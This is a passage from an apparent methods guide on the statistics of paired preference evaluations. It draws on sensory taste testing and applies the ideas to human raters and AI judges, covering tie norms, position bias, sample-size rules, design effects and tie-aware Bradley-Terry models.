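Christensen and colleagues compared five chi-square tests in simulations and found two that keep false positives under control at the sample sizes researchers actually use, while still detecting real differences well. The result of one of these two can be split into parts, which is useful because the answers can depart from the norm in two ways. A may beat B, or there may be fewer ties than the norm. Suppose the norm is 35% for each item and 30% ties, and a new pair gets 45%, 45% and 10%. Neither item is ahead, but with so few ties, people probably do perceive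 a difference and disagree about which item they prefer. Ennis and Ennis pointed out that a norm can reveal groups with opposing preferences even if each person judges only once, without the replicated tests researchers otherwise use.

A norm only works for people like those who produced it. In *Biases in paired preference tests* (2019), Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues had 96 Americans and 192 Japanese compare six pairs of grapefruit juices. In three of the pairs, the two juices were identical, and for these 24% of the American answers were "no preference", compared with 9% of the Japanese ones. Suppose a company collects 200 Japanese judgments of two identical juices and gets 91 preferences for one, 18 ties and 91 preferences for the other. These results fit the Japanese norm exactly. But the American norm predicts 48 ties, which gives a chi-square of about 25 and a p-value below 0.00001,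 so a company using it would wrongly conclude that people can taste a difference. AI teams often hire raters in several countries, and a change of supplier could shift the tie rate in the same way.

### Placebo pairs made of text

The simplest placebo pair for AI outputs is the same text twice. It works for checking attention, since a rater who prefers one of two identical paragraphs probably hasn't read them. But it makes a poor norm for tie rates, because raters can see that the paragraphs match word for word and will start to look for the trick. They will call such pairs ties more often than they would two equally good outputs that are worded differently.

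Two samples from one model provide a better norm. Language models usually pick words with some randomness, so the same model given the same prompt twice will write two different answers. To the rater, they look like any other pair. Because both answers come from the same model, wins must split evenly over many pairs, apart from any effect of position. The useful measurement is the share of ties.

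Suppose raters record ties on 40% of pairs when both answers come from A, and on 40% when one comes from A and the other from B. They then find answers from the two systems no easier to tell apart than two answers from A. Preferring one of two identical chips is a mistake, but a rater can be right to prefer one of two answers from the same model, since one may contain an error that the other lacks. The norm describes what to expect from two equally good systems, and can't be used to judge whether a rater was right on a given pair.

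The placebo pairs should use the same prompts as the real comparison, because easy prompts produce more ties. They should also include pairs from each system, because a model with more varied answers will produce fewer ties with itself.

Discrimination tests also work on text. In a triangle test, the rater reads two answers from system A and one from system B to the same prompt, then picks the one from the different system. The one change is that each answer must be a fresh sample, because if the tester shows the same answer from A twice, the rater can find the odd one out by matching words. The team with a cheaper replacement model can use this to test directly whether users would notice the switch. The binomial calculation from the bread example applies unchanged, provided each rater does the test once.

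### AI judges and the order of the outputs

AI judges need their own checks. A convenient one is to show the judge the same pair twice with the order swapped. A judge that attends only to content will pick the same output both times, while one that favours the first slot will pick A in one order and B in the other. People can favour a slot too. Hasegawa and colleagues found no clear sign of this in juice comparisons, but they still recommend balancing the order.

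Some judges reverse their verdicts much more often than others when the order of the two responses is swapped. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested this on *LLMBar*, a set of pairs in which one response is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. Swapping the order changed 32% of the verdicts of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 12 to 15% of those of several larger MiniMax models. Across eight judges, the more accurate ones reversed less often (a correlation of −0.96), but this was on one data set, and even the best judges reversed some verdicts.

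Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) report a higher figure in *Who Judges Matters*. They used four families of older open-weight models as judges and found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed. If a judge picks A with probability p each time, independently and regardless of order, the two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. Position must therefore have affected some of the verdicts, as indecision alone can't produce a rate of 55.4%. The judges must have followed position on at least 11% of pairs, even if they chose at random on all the others.

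*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) seems to contradict this. Five models released in 2024 and 2025 judged 50 placebo pairs of identical responses. The share of verdicts for the first response exceeded the share for the second by at most four percentage points, and Soumik calls position bias negligible. But identical text is as poor a placebo for AI judges as it is for people. The measure counts a tie as zero, and an AI judge shown the same text twice can recognise that and answer "tie". Order may still affect its verdict when the outputs differ and the choice is close. Soumik's own results suggest this, since some of the judges that did well on identical pairs often changed their verdicts on real ones.

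Many researchers record reversals as ties. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a typical example, GPT-5.1 judged each pair in both orders, and an output won only if it won both times. This rule prevents a judge from awarding wins by position. But a tie can then mean either that the judge found the outputs equal both times or that it chose a different output each time.

Soumik's experiment shows how much these ties depend on the judge's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 judged 400 pairs from *MT-Bench*, a set of conversations for which human preferences are available. With a minimal prompt and the swap rule, 32.8% of the pairs ended as ties. When the prompt required step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, only 12.5% of the same pairs tied under the same rule. Someone who saw only the tie rates might think the second result came from systems that differed more.

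On the MT-Bench pairs, the rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people from 63.5% to 68.2%, presumably because people also find many of those pairs close. But it made all five judges less accurate on 200 LLMBar pairs, where one response is always better. GPT-4o fell from 73.4% to 62.3%. If a judge picks the better response in one order and the worse in the other, the rule discards both verdicts and records a tie, which is always an error on LLMBar.

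A team should store the judge's verdicts from both presentation orders and report reversals separately from pairs that the judge called a tie both times. If it can collect only one verdict per pair, it should randomise the order, as it would for human raters.

### How often AI judges record ties

Tie rates vary widely even without the swap rule. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 open-weight models compare 13,952 pairs of arguments that people had already judged. The human judges recorded ties on 14.4% of pairs for logic, 15.6% for how well an argument served the discussion, and 17.6% for rhetoric.

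Mistral-7B, a small model, recorded ties on 92.1% of the pairs when judging logic with a prompt that listed criteria to think through. When the prompt instead gave three worked examples, one of them a tie, its tie rate dropped to 1.0%, and it chose the second argument 94.6% of the time. We can't learn anything about the arguments from either result. Llama-70B, which agreed best with people overall, recorded ties on only 0.6 to 4.2% of pairs, depending on the prompt and the dimension, so it can rarely have matched a human tie.

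Repeating the question would not have exposed the problem either, because a judge can be consistently wrong about how often things are equal. Ocampo and colleagues ran every comparison three times, and the models gave different answers in fewer than 8% of cases. An identicality norm for an AI judge therefore applies to one model with one prompt, and the team has to measure it again after changing either. But a thousand placebo judgments by an AI judge cost far less than a thousand by people.

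### Where the analogy with tasting fails

The result of a discrimination test on text depends heavily on how long raters spend reading, because anyone can reread two answers and, given enough time, find every word that differs. In a taste test, the sip is gone once swallowed, and most people can't reliably detect a trace of extra sugar however hard they try. With text, a d-prime from raters who spent thirty seconds may not hold for raters who spent five minutes, so a team should have its raters read the answers as its users would.

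Raters can also notice a difference in wording without understanding it. Two functions for finding a median may differ by a single character that every rater can see, but only a programmer will know that one of them gives wrong results. A difference that nobody notices in a text may be a wrong dose, whereas a difference in food that nobody can taste usually doesn't affect the eater's enjoyment. So if raters can't tell two models' outputs apart, that is a reason to switch to the cheaper model for thank-you notes but not for medical advice.

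Raters can also pass a triangle test by spotting a difference that may not matter. If system A always uses bullet points and system B never does, passing shows only that raters can see the bullet points. Soumik tested the effect of formatting with pairs that gave the same content once in markdown and once in plain prose. An ideal judge would presumably call these a tie, but four of the five AI judges chose the formatted version far more often. On 30 of the pairs, those four chose it 73 to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. Two people are too few to show what readers in general want, and some readers do find formatted text easier to use. But the gap is wide enough that a team comparing a system that uses bullet points with one that doesn't should include such pairs among its placebos, or strip the formatting before the judge sees the outputs.

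## Deciding how many raters and prompts to use

The number of judgments a team needs depends mostly on how small a lead it wants to detect. It also depends on how many judgments come from the same raters or concern the same prompts, because those judgments partly repeat one another.

### The basic rule

Take decisive judgments only, and suppose for now that they are independent. Let δ be the distance between A's true share of them and one half. If the systems are equally good, A's observed share of n judgments has a standard error of 0.5/√n. A test at the 5% level counts a lead as significant when the observed share is at least 1.96 standard errors from one half. To pass that cut-off 90% of the time, the true share has to lie a further 1.28 standard errors out, because a normally distributed estimate falls short by more than that only 10% of the time. So

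δ = (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5/√n

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) = 2.63/δ²

The 90% is the test's power, its chance of detecting a real lead. A team that accepts 80% power can replace 2.63 with 1.96.

In the running example, A won 70 of 120 decisive judgments, or 58.3%, so δ is 0.083 and the rule gives 379 decisive judgments. Since 40% of the judgments were ties, the team would need about 630 in all. With the 120 decisive judgments it has, it would miss a true lead of this size more than half the time.

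| True decisive win rate | δ | Decisive judgments needed | All judgments needed if 40% are ties |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 52% | 0.02 | 6,575 | 10,958 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 1,052 | 1,753 |
| 58.3% | 0.083 | 379 | 631 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 | 438 |
| 65% | 0.15 | 117 | 195 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 66 | 110 |

Halving the lead quadruples the number of judgments needed. A separate calculation in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether AI judges favour their own medical answers, gives 114 judgments for a 65% win rate, close to the 117 here.

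### How small the leads are in practice

In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) applied the rule to existing votes. On Chatbot Arena, 34 pairs of models had at least 200 decisive votes. Half of these pairs had a δ of about 0.32 or more, so 26 votes would have been enough to find the winner. But six pairs (17.6%) had a δ of 0.10 or less, and a typical one of these would need about 500 votes. Lee concludes that when a comparison finds no winner, the usual reason is too few votes, and that developers shouldn't treat that result as proof that the two models are equally good.

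Close pairs also appeared outside chat. They made up 14.2% of comparisons in Pick-a-Pic, a set of preferences between AI-generated images, and 41% in BigCodeArena, where people can run the code before voting. Both figures are rough because Lee required only ten decisive votes per comparison. Even if the true win rate is 70%, ten votes will split 6 to 4 or closer about a third of the time.

Lee also argues that a fixed set of well-chosen prompts makes leads easier to detect, citing MT-Bench as an example. The evidence is mixed. Three of the 15 MT-Bench pairs (20%) were close by the same definition, and the median δ was 0.285, slightly below Arena's. But in samples of 50 votes, MT-Bench gave clearer results, with a median z of 6.56 against 3.87 for Arena.

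Lee's explanation is that win rates vary less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench. For the same pairs of models, the variance between prompts was 0.102 on Arena and 0.066 on MT-Bench. But for any given pair of models, more than 99.9% of Arena's prompts had a single vote. The win rate on such a prompt can only be 0 or 1, so disagreement between voters looks like variation between prompts. MT-Bench averages several votes per prompt, which removes some of that noise. The difference in variance may therefore reflect the number of votes per prompt more than the choice of prompts.

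Lee proves that if the systems might differ on any type of prompt, the safest plan is to divide the judgments among prompt types in proportion to their share of use. A team that tries to save money by concentrating on the prompts it expects to separate the systems best may collect few judgments on coding, for instance, and later find that coding was where the systems differed.

The alternative is to judge a few prompts of every type, keep the 10 to 30% of types with the largest apparent leads, and spend the rest of the budget on those. In Lee's simulations, this helped when a few types accounted for most of the difference and hurt otherwise. When Lee replayed real votes, the method brought no gain on Arena and raised average power on MT-Bench from 6.7% to 8.1%, which is still far too low to be useful. The final comparison also covers only the selected types of prompt, and a lead on those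 may not hold for everything users ask.

### Is dropping ties a best case?

Lee's analysis drops ties, which Lee calls a best case because every remaining judgment favors one side. Ties made up 11.4% of votes in the median Arena pair and 21.1% in the close pairs.

An appendix tries two alternatives. One counts a tie as half a vote for each model, and the other counts every tie as a loss for the same model. At the tenth percentile of Arena pairs, δ fell from 0.133 with ties dropped to 0.105 with half votes and 0.093 with ties as losses. Lee's estimate of the votes needed rose from 186 to 300 and 385. (Lee's own formula gives 149, 239 and 304 for these values, about a fifth lower.)

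The increase for half votes comes from a mistake about noise. Half votes do shrink the lead, but they also make the total less variable, because a tie always adds exactly half a point. If t is the share of ties, the lead shrinks to (1 − t)δ, while the variance of one judgment falls from about 1/4 to about (1 − t)/4. The number of judgments needed, ties included, is then

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × (1 − t)/4 ÷ ((1 − t)²δ²) = 2.63 / ((1 − t)δ²)

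Splitting ties into half votes requires the same total number of judgments as dropping them. In the running example, half votes give A 110 points out of 200, a lead of 0.05. The simple rule then gives 1,052 judgments, but with the right variance the answer is 631, as before. Dropping ties seems to require fewer judgments only because the rule then leaves out the ties, which the team still has to collect.

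Counting ties as losses is harder to defend. It would turn A's 70 to 50 lead into a 70 to 130 deficit, and collecting more data would not make that a sensible measure of which system people prefer.

Dropping ties is close to the worst option when a team wants to know whether raters perceive a difference. A tie rate well below the identicality norm suggests that they do, even if the decisive judgments split evenly. Without the ties, the team would see only the even split, no matter how many decisive judgments it collected.

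### Why repeated judgments count for less

The rule assumes that judgments are independent. But two raters who judge the same prompt see the same two outputs, and if one contains an obvious error, both will probably vote against it. A rater who likes long answers will also apply that preference to all twenty prompts in a batch.

The usual measure of this overlap is the correlation ρ between two judgments in the same group, where a group is either one prompt or one rater. If ρ is 0.2 within prompts and the systems are level overall, two raters forced to choose on the same prompt will agree 60% of the time instead of 50%. With m judgments in each group, the variance of the average grows by a factor that the statistician Leslie Kish named the design effect:

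design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of judgments by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent judgments that would be equally informative. Here are two ways to collect 200 judgments:

| Design | Correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 prompts, 5 raters each | 0.2 within prompts | 1.80 | 111 |
| 10 raters, 20 judgments each | 0.05 within raters | 1.95 | 103 |

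With twenty judgments per rater, even a correlation of 0.05 between judgments by the same rater reduces the effective sample size by nearly half. A study can also have correlation among judgments of the same prompt. If ten raters give 20 judgments each, covering 40 prompts five times over, the design effect is 1 + 0.80 + 0.95 = 2.75, where 0.80 comes from repeated prompts and 0.95 from repeated raters. The 200 judgments then count as about 73 independent ones.

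Real correlations can be this large. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people AI systems mention in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026), 124 crowd workers rated conversations about films on five-point scales. Differences between the conversations accounted for 12 to 30% of the variance in ratings, depending on which quality was rated.

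Some of their raters were also much stricter than others, which hid most of the agreement until the researchers adjusted for this. Comparisons avoid this problem because a strict rater marks down both outputs, but they don't remove differences in taste.

Lee checked for correlation within prompts on Arena and found that it made no difference. However, Lee could hardly have detected any, because almost every prompt had only one vote for a given pair. Lee didn't check whether votes by the same person were correlated.

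Collecting more judgments from the same people eventually stops helping. R raters can provide the equivalent of at most R/ρ independent judgments, where ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same rater. With a correlation of 0.05, ten raters can provide at most 200, well short of the 630 that the running example needs. Sixty raters could reach 630 with 21 judgments each, or 1,260 in all. A hundred raters would need only nine each, or 900 in all.

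The limit is much tighter when an AI judge rates the same item repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between repeated ratings of the same item, so ten ratings were equivalent to 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A team using an AI judge should therefore spend its budget on new prompts rather than repeated ratings.

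Statistical software can correct for grouped data during analysis, usually with cluster-robust standard errors, which estimate the noise from the differences between groups. But according to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, these standard errors tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 groups, a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8 to 12% of the time. Recruiting at least 50 raters avoids most of this problem.

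### These raters or people in general

Correlation within raters matters when the conclusion is about people beyond the panel. Suppose a publisher wants a drafting tool for its five editors, and all five take part in the test. Their tastes are part of what the publisher wants to measure, so it needs only enough prompts to measure them well. If the same five people stand in for the tool's future customers, the publisher has a sample of five customers, no matter how many prompts it adds.

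Whether votes are treated as independent can decide the result. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven student readers compare 20 pairs of short stories, one by GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and one by the older GPT-4o. GPT-5 won 62.9% of the 140 forced choices. If the votes were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 55% to 71%, which excludes an even split. The researchers allowed for differences between readers and between pairs, and their interval runs from 45.7% to 80.8%, which includes an even split and is about as wide as 29 independent votes would give. In 12 of the study's 18 analyses, readers varied more than story pairs.

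Even the wider interval applies only to people like the seven readers, whom the researchers chose from 70 applicants in the English and psychology departments of one university. Other readers may want different things from a story.

*Who and What?* (2026) reanalysed POPQUORN, a data set of text ratings by people from different backgrounds. The original analysis allowed for differences between texts but not between raters, and found several significant effects. None of them remained significant when the new analysis allowed for both.

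### More prompts or more raters per prompt

With a fixed budget, each extra rater on one prompt leaves one fewer judgment for other prompts. Suppose a team can afford 200 judgments, each from a different person, and judgments on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2. One rater per prompt gives an effective sample size of 200. Two per prompt give 167, five give 111, and ten give 71. So if new prompts cost nothing and the team only wants the average win rate, it should use one rater per prompt.

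But prompts do sometimes cost money, for example when doctors have to write them. If a prompt costs c times as much as a judgment, the best number of raters per prompt is

K = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ)

With ρ = 0.2 and prompts that cost four times as much as judgments, K is 4.

Evidence from machine translation supports rating more items rather than collecting more ratings per item. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, with three translators for every document. They simulated smaller studies and checked how often a repeat study would put the systems in the same order wherever the original had found a significant difference. For a fixed number of ratings, they recommend rating as many items as possible once each, and giving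 all raters equal shares of the work so that one fast rater's taste doesn't dominate the result. They warn that other tasks may have different sources of noise.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) supports the same conclusion for labels of emotion in conversations. At all 15 budgets tested, spreading the labels across items worked better than concentrating them on fewer items. In three data sets, the first extra label on an item improved predictions roughly two and a half to three times as much as the second.

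Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) found in *Forest vs Tree* that using more raters per item often worked better. They simulated two AI models, one slightly worse than the other, and compared both with human labels based on five real data sets. They varied the total number of labels from 100 to 50,000 and the number per item from 1 to 500, and looked for the fewest total labels that could reliably identify the better model.

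The best design depended on how models were scored. For DICES, a data set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, the cheapest design for measuring accuracy (how often a model matched the raters' most common answer) used 1,000 labels with one rater per conversation. The cheapest design for measuring how closely a model matched the whole spread of answers used 500 labels with 80 raters per conversation. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, therefore recommend collecting more items to learn the majority answer and more raters, often more than ten per item, to learn the range of opinion.

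A similar earlier study, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), found that up to 100 ratings per item could be worthwhile. But with 80 raters per conversation, 500 labels cover only about six conversations. That can be enough in a simulation that draws every item from the same distribution, but six real conversations can't represent everything people ask a chatbot.

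*Forest vs Tree* also treated one person's answers to different items as unrelated. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They could do so on DICES because all 123 raters had judged all 350 conversations. They resampled the data both by picking new raters for each conversation and by picking one set of raters and keeping all their answers together.

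Keeping the answers together raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 for two measures of the spread of opinion. For accuracy, the best number stayed at 40, but the evidence became weaker, with the p-value for the same 5,000 labels rising from 0.019 to 0.045. The researchers tested no number above 100, so the best number may be higher. When they made the two models more alike, the best number rose only from 80 to 100.

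This finding conflicts less with Riley and colleagues' advice than it seems to. When every rater judges every conversation, adding people to the study also adds raters per conversation. A team that gives different prompts to different raters can have 100 people and still collect only one judgment per prompt. That is usually the best design for estimating an average win rate. A team needs several raters per prompt if it wants to know where people disagree, and even then a majority of three is weak evidence about any one prompt.

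In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected more than 120,000 comparisons of seven systems that read text aloud in Indian languages. The ranking became stable with about 100 raters when they compared all seven systems, and with about 200 when they compared only five. With 200 raters, they needed about 1,000 different sentences to get a stable ranking. These numbers may be somewhat low because the researchers checked each small sample against the full ranking, which includes the same votes. Systems with similar scores also remained hard to separate.

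### Why sensory standards use panels of different sizes

Food scientists have long chosen very different panel sizes for different questions. ISO's *Sensory analysis* (1983), an international standard since replaced, set a minimum of seven experts or 20 qualified assessors for tests such as which drink is sweeter. For preference tests, it asked for at least 30 untrained people and, if possible, one hundred or several hundred. The current edition, ISO (2005), covers differences in a named property such as sweetness.

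A trained tasting panel works like a measuring instrument, because its question has a right answer and training makes the tasters more accurate and more alike. Even so, a panel of seven can detect only obvious differences. The result is significant only if all seven tasters are right, so 90% power requires each to be right 98.5% of the time, which corresponds to a d-prime of about 3. With 20 tasters, each needs to be right about 83% of the time for the same power, a d-prime of about 1.4.

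In a preference test, people who are equally good at tasting may still prefer different products, so the panel has to be large enough to represent the people who will buy the product. Thirty people is a small panel, because it gives 90% power only if about 78% of consumers prefer the same product, whereas 61% is enough with 200 people. ISO's 1983 standard let supervisors show the panel sample products and discuss them before a test of sweetness, but advised against doing so before a preference test.

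AI teams face questions of both fact and taste. Three programmers may be enough to establish that a function for finding the median fails on lists of even length. Whether users prefer a short or a chatty explanation of it is a matter of taste, and three programmers can't represent all users. Training raters with detailed guidelines makes them agree more, so the team needs fewer of them. But their votes then show which output fits the guidelines better, and users may care about different things.

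### Planning from a pilot

Lee suggests starting with a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments, putting the observed δ into the rule, and checking whether the team can collect that many judgments. In Lee's example, a system wins 56% of 50 judgments, so δ is 0.06 and the rule gives 731 judgments.

A single vote can change the answer greatly. The system won 28 of the 50. With 29 wins the rule would give 411 judgments, and with 27 it would give 1,644. The 95% interval for the true win rate runs from 42% to 70%, so the number needed could be as low as 67, or the system may have no lead at all. The 379 in the running example has the same weakness, because it comes from only 120 decisive judgments.

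Lee found that margins from the first 50 votes on Arena had a correlation of 0.93 with the final margins. So a pilot can separate lopsided pairs from close ones, but it can't distinguish a δ of 0.04 from one of 0.08, though the smaller δ requires four times as many judgments. If a team goes ahead only when the pilot results look promising, the leads it plans from will be too large on average, and it will collect too few judgments.

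It is safer to choose δ by asking what lead would change the team's decision, and to use the pilot for the other quantities:

1. Choose the smallest lead worth acting on. If the team would switch systems for a decisive win rate of 58%, δ is 0.08 and the rule gives 411 decisive judgments.
2. Run a pilot in which, say, 12 raters all judge the same 10 prompts. This gives the share of ties and rough correlations within prompts and within raters.
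3. Allow for ties. If 40% of the pilot judgments are ties, 411/0.6 gives 685 judgments.
4. Allow for repeated judgments. If each rater will judge ten prompts that nobody else sees, and the correlation within raters is 0.05, the design effect is 1.45. The team needs about 990 judgments, or 100 raters.
5. Repeat the calculation with less favourable numbers. A correlation of 0.10 would raise the total to about 1,300.

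Errors in the tie rate change the total in step 3 less than errors in δ do. If half the judgments turn out to be ties, the total rises from 685 to 822.

The same approach works for AI judges. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends running a small pilot with several judge models on the same items, then calculating the error to expect from larger designs. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on this method, separates the variation due to the judge model, its prompt and repeated runs, so that a team can see whether to use more models, prompts or runs.

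Ranking many systems is too complicated for a simple sample-size formula, but a team can simulate the study. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) simulated a study of 24 systems in which each participant made 30 comparisons. The simulation needed at least 80 participants to recover the ranking 90% of the time, and the actual study recruited 106.

If the budget is fixed, the team can calculate the smallest lead it could reliably detect, which is δ = 1.62/√n. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports this kind of figure alongside its results. Suppose the 200 judgments in the running example came from ten raters and 40 prompts, with the correlations used above. The 120 decisive judgments would count as about 44 independent ones, and the team could expect to detect a lead only if A's true decisive win rate were about 75%.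 Asking 200 people to judge one prompt each would lower that threshold to about 65% for the same money.

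## Fitting a model that gives ties a probability

In the running example, the Bradley-Terry model can use only 120 of the 200 judgments, because the other 80 are ties and the model gives ties no probability. Two extensions do, one published by P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper in 1967 and the other by R. R. Davidson in 1970. They start from different ideas of what a tie is, so they can give different estimates of how far apart two systems are.

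### Rao-Kupper: differences too small to notice

Suppose a rater's impression of how much better A is than B equals the true difference in strength, d = s_A − s_B, plus random noise. If the noise follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal) and the rater picks A whenever the impression is above zero, A wins with probability σ(d), as in the Bradley-Terry model.

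As *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959) points out, a method that prohibits ties in effect assumes that judges can perceive every difference, however small. Rao and Kupper replaced that assumption with a threshold, η, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Paired comparison model* describes as the judge's threshold of sensory perception. The rater picks A if the impression is above η, picks B if it is below −η, and otherwise records a tie:

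P(A wins) = σ(d − η)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − η)

P(tie) = 1 − σ(d − η) − σ(−d − η)

Most papers write the model with π = exp(s) for each strength and θ = exp(η) for the threshold, as Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, does:

P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + θπ_B)

P(B wins) = π_B / (π_B + θπ_A)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)π_Aπ_B / [(π_A + θπ_B)(π_B + θπ_A)]

When θ = 1, the threshold is zero and the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. Two equally strong items tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1).

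The tie probability is θ² − 1 times the product of the two win probabilities, which makes the model easy to fit by hand. In the running example, A won 35% of judgments, B won 25% and 40% were ties, so

θ² − 1 = 0.40 / (0.35 × 0.25) = 4.57, and θ = 2.36

π_A/π_B = θ × 0.35/0.65 = 1.27, and d = ln 1.27 = 0.24

### Davidson: a tie as a third option

Davidson began with a rule about choice. The choice axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, from 1959, says that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on offer. If raters prefer A to B by 7 to 5 when they have to choose, a new "no preference" button should take votes from both in proportion and leave the odds at 7 to 5. So

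P(A wins) / P(B wins) = π_A / π_B

The Rao-Kupper model breaks this rule, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, note.

Davidson's second rule makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

P(tie) = ν√(P(A wins) × P(B wins))

The geometric mean of two strengths lies halfway between them on a log scale, so a tie behaves like a third competitor whose strength is always midway between the other two. *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (Edwards, 2025) describes a related chess model that actually adds a third competitor, a "draw monster" that wins every drawn game.

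The three probabilities must add up to 1. Dividing that sum by P(A wins) gives 1/P(A wins) = 1 + π_B/π_A + ν√(π_B/π_A), and therefore

P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_Aπ_B))

P(B wins) = π_B / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_Aπ_B))

P(tie) = ν√(π_Aπ_B) / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_Aπ_B))

When ν = 0 there are no ties. Equally strong items tie with probability ν/(2 + ν).

For a single pair, the two rules directly give a strength difference of ln(70/50) = 0.34 and ν = 80/√(70 × 50) = 1.35.

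### The normal version, and ordered regression

W. A. Glenn and H. A. David published a threshold model with normal noise in 1960, before Rao and Kupper's logistic one. Food scientists use it under the name 2-AC (two-alternative choice). *Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol* (Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff, 2012) describes it as a 2-AFC (two-alternative forced choice) test with a "no difference" option, technically identical to a preference test with a no-preference option.

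As in the 2-AFC test, differences between impressions have a standard deviation of √2. With threshold τ,

P(A wins) = Φ((d-prime − τ)/√2)

P(B wins) = Φ((−d-prime − τ)/√2)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

The model can be fitted by hand from the points below which a standard normal variable falls 35% and 25% of the time, −0.385 and −0.674. Multiplying these by √2 gives −0.545 and −0.954. Half the gap between the two products is d-prime, 0.20, and their average with the sign reversed is τ, 0.75. Some papers set the standard deviation of the difference to 1 instead, which changes the results to 0.14 and 0.53.

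Both threshold models are a form of ordered regression, which statisticians use for answers such as "poor", "fair" and "good". The answers "B", "tie" and "A" lie in order along one scale, with cut-offs at −η and η. If F is the cumulative distribution of the noise, then

P(B wins) = F(−η − d)

P(B wins or tie) = F(η − d)

Agresti (1992) shows in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* that a logistic F gives the Rao-Kupper model and a normal F gives Glenn and David's. A graded scale only needs more cut-offs.

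A team can therefore fit these models with ordinary statistical software. The R companion to the same 2-AC paper (Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff, 2023) analyses ten answers (two for one product, two ties and six for the other) with both a specialised sensory package and a general ordered regression. Both give a d-prime of 0.77 and a threshold of 0.42. With only ten answers, the 95% interval for d-prime runs from −0.27 to 1.86.

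Davidson's model is an ordered regression too, but of a different kind. Agresti describes a version that models the odds between neighbouring answers. With three answers it becomes

ln[P(A wins)/P(tie)] = δ − T

ln[P(tie)/P(B wins)] = δ + T

Adding the equations gives ln[P(A wins)/P(B wins)] = 2δ. Subtracting them gives P(tie) = exp(T) × √(P(A wins) × P(B wins)), which is Davidson's rule with ν = exp(T). *Paired comparisons with ties* (Linacre, 1995) offers the same pair of equations, plus a term for order, as an alternative to Davidson's approach, but the two are algebraically the same model with the strengths halved.

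### Symbols in other papers

Readers need to check how each paper defines its tie parameter. Chen and colleagues write Davidson's tie term as 2ν√(π_Aπ_B), so their ν = 1 is ν = 2 in the formulas above. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) puts ν on a log scale, so its ν = 0 is ν = 1 above, which gives plenty of ties. Hunter uses θ for both models. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) write δ for Davidson's ν in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) writes κ for θ.

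The table gives the value at which two equally strong items tie half the time.

| Source | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---:|---:|
| Formulas above | θ = 3 | ν = 2 |
| Hunter | θ = 3 | θ = 2 |
| Chen and colleagues | ν = 3 | ν = 1 |
| Firth and colleagues | – | δ = 2 |
| *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* | κ = 3 | ν = 2 |
| *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* | – | ν = 0.69 |

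### Why the estimates differ

The table lists several estimates of A's lead from the same 200 judgments. The last column converts each estimate into the share of votes A would get if raters could not record ties.

| Method | A's lead | A's share under forced choice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drop the ties | 0.34 | 58.3% |
| Davidson | 0.34 | 58.3% |
| Rao-Kupper | 0.24 | 56.0% |
| 2-AC | 0.20 | 55.7% |
| Count each tie as half a win | 0.20 | 55.0% |

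Some of the disagreement comes from the units. The Rao-Kupper lead is in log-odds, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1.81. The 2-AC lead is in units of one item's noise, where the difference between two items has a standard deviation of 1.41. Dividing each lead by its standard deviation gives 0.13 and 0.14, which are nearly equal. The 0.20 from half wins is in log-odds, so it matches the 2-AC figure only by coincidence.

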